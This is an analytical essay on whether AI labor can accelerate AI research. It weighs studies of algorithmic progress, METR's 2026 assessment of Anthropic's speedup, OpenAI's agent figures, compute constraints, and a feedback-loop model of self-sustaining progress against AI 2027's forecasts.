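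The second improvement was a better balance between model size and training data, which contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, and the transformer alone for 72%. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had credited the transformer with only about 20%.

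Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from small experiments, as they did with that second improvement. In 2020, researchers recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022, another group found that model size and data should grow equally. The first group was wrong partly because its models were small. Both recipes worked about equally well at the sizes it tested, and the difference appeared only at larger scales.

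Some scale-dependent ideas are easier to spot than others. The growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues report imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about fivefold when compute grows a hundredfold. An experiment at 1% of full size would have shown a 70-fold advantage instead of a 352-fold one, but even the smaller advantage would be hard to miss. A new idea could depend on scale just as strongly but only double efficiency at full size. At 1% of full size, it would need about two and a half times as much compute as the existing method, and most researchers would reject it.

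Good judgement can partly solve this problem. Researchers can test an idea at several small sizes and check whether its advantage is growing, as Gundlach and colleagues did. But a small error in the measured trend grows large when extrapolated to frontier scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their multipliers may be sensitive to such errors, and that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

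A company with fixed compute would also lose one source of past improvement, which was using the same algorithms at ever larger scale, where they had a bigger advantage. AI 2027's multipliers would not change, because they compare two companies with equally fixed compute. But 25 years of progress with fixed compute might bring less improvement than 25 years at the historical rate.

The study covers only the main training stage and ends in 2023. It leaves out reinforcement learning, reasoning models and scaffolding, some of which may be easier to study at small scale.

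### How much compute past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is more encouraging for a company with fixed compute. Barnett estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced half of them with only eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that limits on compute alone probably would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

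In Dean's forecast, the leading company has about a million H100-equivalents for experiments in early 2027. That is enough for 125,000 projects with eight chips each, so the company could pursue many ideas that need little compute.

Barnett's result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues, because he counts innovations and they measure gains. Half of the innovations could require little compute and still provide only a small share of the total improvement.

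Barnett also found that the compute behind the more expensive innovations doubled every year. This may be because researchers used more chips as they got them, in which case a fixed supply might still be enough. But if the remaining ideas need larger tests, a company that made ten years of progress in one year would need about 1,000 times as much compute for each new innovation of this kind.

### Does taste go stale?

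Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate beyond human ability because they see no sign of a limit among the best researchers. TasteVal partly supports this extrapolation, because Opus 5.5 did better than the best expert attempts and the trend had not slowed. But all of its tasks had solutions that a skilled person could reach by combining known methods.

*Research is exploration*, a comment on the AI Futures Model, argues that researchers develop taste by seeing how experiments turn out, directly or through textbooks and colleagues. This experience becomes less relevant as a field moves on. A company would therefore have to keep running new experiments just to maintain its taste, and better taste could not fully make up for limited compute.

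A simple model shows what this would mean. Suppose each experiment adds an amount *a* to taste (T), and each unit of progress makes a fraction *d* of existing taste obsolete. Progress equals taste times the number of experiments, so researchers with better taste also make their own experience obsolete faster. Taste stops rising when

T = √(a/d)

The number of experiments cancels out. To have ten times the taste, AI researchers would have to learn 100 times as much from each experiment, or their experience would have to go out of date 100 times more slowly. If better taste also helped them learn more taste from each experiment, a tenfold improvement in either would be enough.

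This does not set a fixed limit, because AI may learn from experience much more efficiently than people. A human researcher follows only a small part of a company's work, whereas an AI could train on the records of every experiment the company has run. Its judgement might also apply more broadly. The models in TasteVal did well on tasks they had never seen, although those tasks were similar to published research.

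Nobody has tested how quickly an AI's research judgement goes out of date. In Epoch AI's test, the best result came from a model that had probably seen the SDPO paper, but that model was also newer and more capable than the two that had not, which could also explain its result. If research ran at 25 times its normal pace, a field would move as far in two weeks as it now does in a year, so a company might have to retrain its AI researchers every few weeks to keep their judgement current.

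## What AI companies observed in 2026

AI agents took over a large part of the daily work at leading AI companies in 2026, so the year partly tests how much extra labor speeds up research. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, roughly the speedup AI 2027 had forecast. But Anthropic was also adding chips, so the extra labor may not explain the whole speedup. A twofold speedup is also too small to show whether the limit is 5 times, 90 times or whether there is no limit.

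### More code and more agents

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a measure closer to research than code output, the share of AI research and development that Claude leads. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while people supervise. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

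OpenAI published figures in September, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and again in November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026):

| At OpenAI | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' success on tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Agents' success on tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
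| Eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

The mix of tasks changed, so the higher success rates may partly reflect better choices about what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

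OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In August, high-level planning still made up very little of what agents wrote.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect is very recent or Kavukcuoglu was using a looser standard.

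A large increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in progress. Suppose coding is half of a researcher's work, labor and compute matter equally, and a Cobb-Douglas formula, which has no ceiling, describes both how code raises research labor and how labor speeds up research. Then 45 times as much code raises research labor by a factor of √45, or 6.7, and speeds up research by √6.7, or 2.6. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the speedup falls to 2.2. It falls further if much of the new code is for products, which don't improve the next model.

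### How fast Anthropic's models improved

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

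Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case the 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

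Anthropic's own estimates were similar. It said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

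The exact value matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of overall progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

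Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published evidence also comes mainly from tasks with clear answers. AI agents did much better on such tasks in TasteVal than they did at inventing a training method in Epoch AI's test, so progress on open-ended work may have sped up less.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

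METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

That leaves experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more chips. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

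software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company responds by using K times as much compute, progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. AI labor would then account for 44% of the acceleration instead of 80%, and the added compute would account for 36%.

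Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a company ought to do, assuming that chips don't get more expensive as it uses more. In practice, Anthropic has to buy chips or take them from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, describes a case in which each doubling of compute makes the next chip 2.5 times as expensive. The company would then add far less compute, and labor's share of the combined gain would rise from 55% to about 80%.

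METR and Tadepalli could both be right about what caused the acceleration. If AI made experiments more worthwhile and Anthropic bought chips in response, AI triggered all of it. But AI 2027's multiplier allows almost no growth in compute, so it excludes the part of the acceleration that came from added chips.

AI 2027 attributes about half of overall progress to software. If AI speeds up only that half, one can convert METR's figures into a rough multiplier:

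multiplier = 1 + 2 × AI's share of the acceleration × (overall pace − 1)

| Overall pace compared with the past | Multiplier if AI labor accounts for 80% | Multiplier if AI labor accounts for 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest estimate) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 2.9 (highest estimate) | 4.0 | 2.7 |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 4 in March 2027. The main estimate fits this path whichever share is right. The estimate for all developers would put Anthropic's multiplier close to OpenBrain's early 2026 value of 1.5.

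Even the main estimate is a comparison with the past, whereas AI 2027 compares a company with a hypothetical version of itself without AI help, which no company runs. Anthropic had more staff and chips in late 2026 than in 2024, which makes AI's contribution look larger than it was. But it had also used up more of the easy ideas and might have slowed down without AI, which would make AI's contribution look smaller than it was.

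AI 2027's forecast that a superhuman coder would speed up AI research fivefold remains untested. Such a system would match a company's best engineer on any coding task, but OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours.

### Agents and experiments share the same chips

OpenAI called compute "another gating factor for progress" and expected it might matter more as other bottlenecks diminish. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose as OpenAI's researchers adopted Codex, reaching a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown significantly.

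METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher who told METR that researchers are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Both can be true if Anthropic can keep getting more chips. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had been expanding their compute faster than the world as a whole, and expected this to continue in 2026. A company that could not add chips might reach the compute limit much sooner.

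AI agents also use some of the chips that could run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) puts AI-driven research at about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute during one week in July.

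If all of that 12% went to running AI workers, it would be about twice the share Dean forecast for 2026. He projected that AI workers would use 4% of the company's total compute, or about 6% of the compute not used for customers or monitoring.

For now, giving research chips to AI workers slows experiments only modestly. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 12% of research compute slows progress by about 6%, which AI workers offset if they raise research labor by 11%. If AI did all the labor, the same formula implies that the company should use 55% of its research chips for AI workers and 45% for everything else. But if labor and compute are strong complements, the share for AI workers should shrink as each one becomes more productive, because experiments are scarce and extra chips would help more there. Dean's forecast for late 2027 looks like this case, with 6% of total compute for AI workers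 and 35% for experiments.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced models for security reasons, and the chips allocated to certain training experiments on them fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, but we can't tell from this how valuable those experiments were.

### How much labor a twofold speedup takes

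Learning about the ceiling from 2026 also requires knowing how much AI increased research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers this from METR's result. She reasons that if overall progress doubled because of better software, software progress must have sped up by more than that, perhaps 2 to 3 times, allowing for uncertainty about AI's share. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, the required increase in labor is the square of this, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so she raises her estimate to about 10 times.

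She means that researchers get as much done as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would help less.

Cotra's figure assumes that σ is 1. With a lower σ, the same speedup would require more labor:

| Speedup of software progress | Labor needed if σ is 1 | Labor needed if σ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 5 times |
| 2.5 | 6 times | 12 times |
| 3 | 9 times | 26 times |

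Anthropic's staff informally reported that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is 0.7, and more labor alone can speed up software progress at most 5 times, that productivity gain would speed it up 2.5 times. If σ is 1 and there is no ceiling, the speedup would be 3.5 times. METR's estimates are too uncertain to show which speedup is closer to the truth, even if the reported 12 is accurate.

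Staff answers to Anthropic's survey may well be inaccurate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

A survey of 101 people at OpenAI suggests a much smaller gain. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team in exchange for three months with frontier agents. If that is the break-even point, agents make the remaining people about 1.7 times as productive. This is a gain in the number of workers rather than their speed, so it isn't directly comparable with 12. Still, the gap is large enough to make any estimate of σ from these surveys unreliable.

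### How close progress is to sustaining itself

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human labor or compute. They model research as a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

An elasticity measures the strength of each link, as the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. If a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up the search for new algorithms by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The existing stock of algorithms also affects the search directly, by making new ideas easier or harder to find. Progress accelerates without outside help if

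direct effect + (capability's effect on research × algorithms' effect on capability) > 1

Because the strengths multiply, one weak link can weaken the whole loop. Experiment compute affects the link from capability to research. If experiments are scarce and labor can't easily replace them, greater AI capability adds less to research, and this link weakens as AI improves. The loop could therefore accelerate progress at first but later become too weak to do so.

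Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how strong that link would have to be. They used two figures:

- **Return to research: about 1.** Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so tripling cumulative research input triples efficiency.
- **Effect of software on capability: about 6.5.** Making software 2.7 times as efficient (a factor of *e*) adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

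For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must make research at least 2.7 times as productive. Each point must therefore add about 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it from Opus 4.7 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than that model, and by April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4.

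Cunningham and colleagues consider even the 9% figure too high, because they think staff overestimate the fourfold gain and because labor is only one input to research. If labor has half the weight and compute stays fixed, the figure falls to about 4%.

The threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate cited, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. A 9% gain would then be enough, but a 4% gain would not. However, agents' use of compute has grown rapidly, so research inputs have recently grown faster than assumed in the model. That would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

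Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and the later reports from Anthropic's staff are consistent with this. If the April figure of 4 and the November figure of 12 are comparable, AI's contribution tripled in about seven months. That increase would meet the 15% threshold if the models gained no more than about seven points over those months, or about three and a half if labor has half the weight.

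Even a strong loop might produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI may quickly improve the parts of model training where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster on chips, while other parts improve slowly. The easy gains are limited, since a program that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Once AI has made them, the slower parts limit overall progress. OpenAI's success rates suggest that AI's help varies a lot from task to task, though its agents did worst on inference code, where results should be relatively easy to check.

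In another version of the model, companies get more compute. Better AI brings in revenue or investment, which companies spend on chips for training, experiments and AI workers. This loop can accelerate progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so by itself. Acceleration at a growing company like Anthropic is therefore not enough to show that software improvement can sustain itself on fixed hardware.

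Fixed hardware could also limit the benefit of new algorithms after researchers have found them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, based on the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that some algorithms work best at large scale:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is below T, better algorithms make AI more capable. Once A passes T, further discoveries have no effect until the company trains with more compute. An AI workforce could then make years of algorithmic progress in a few months, without being delayed by experiments, and still not produce a better model.
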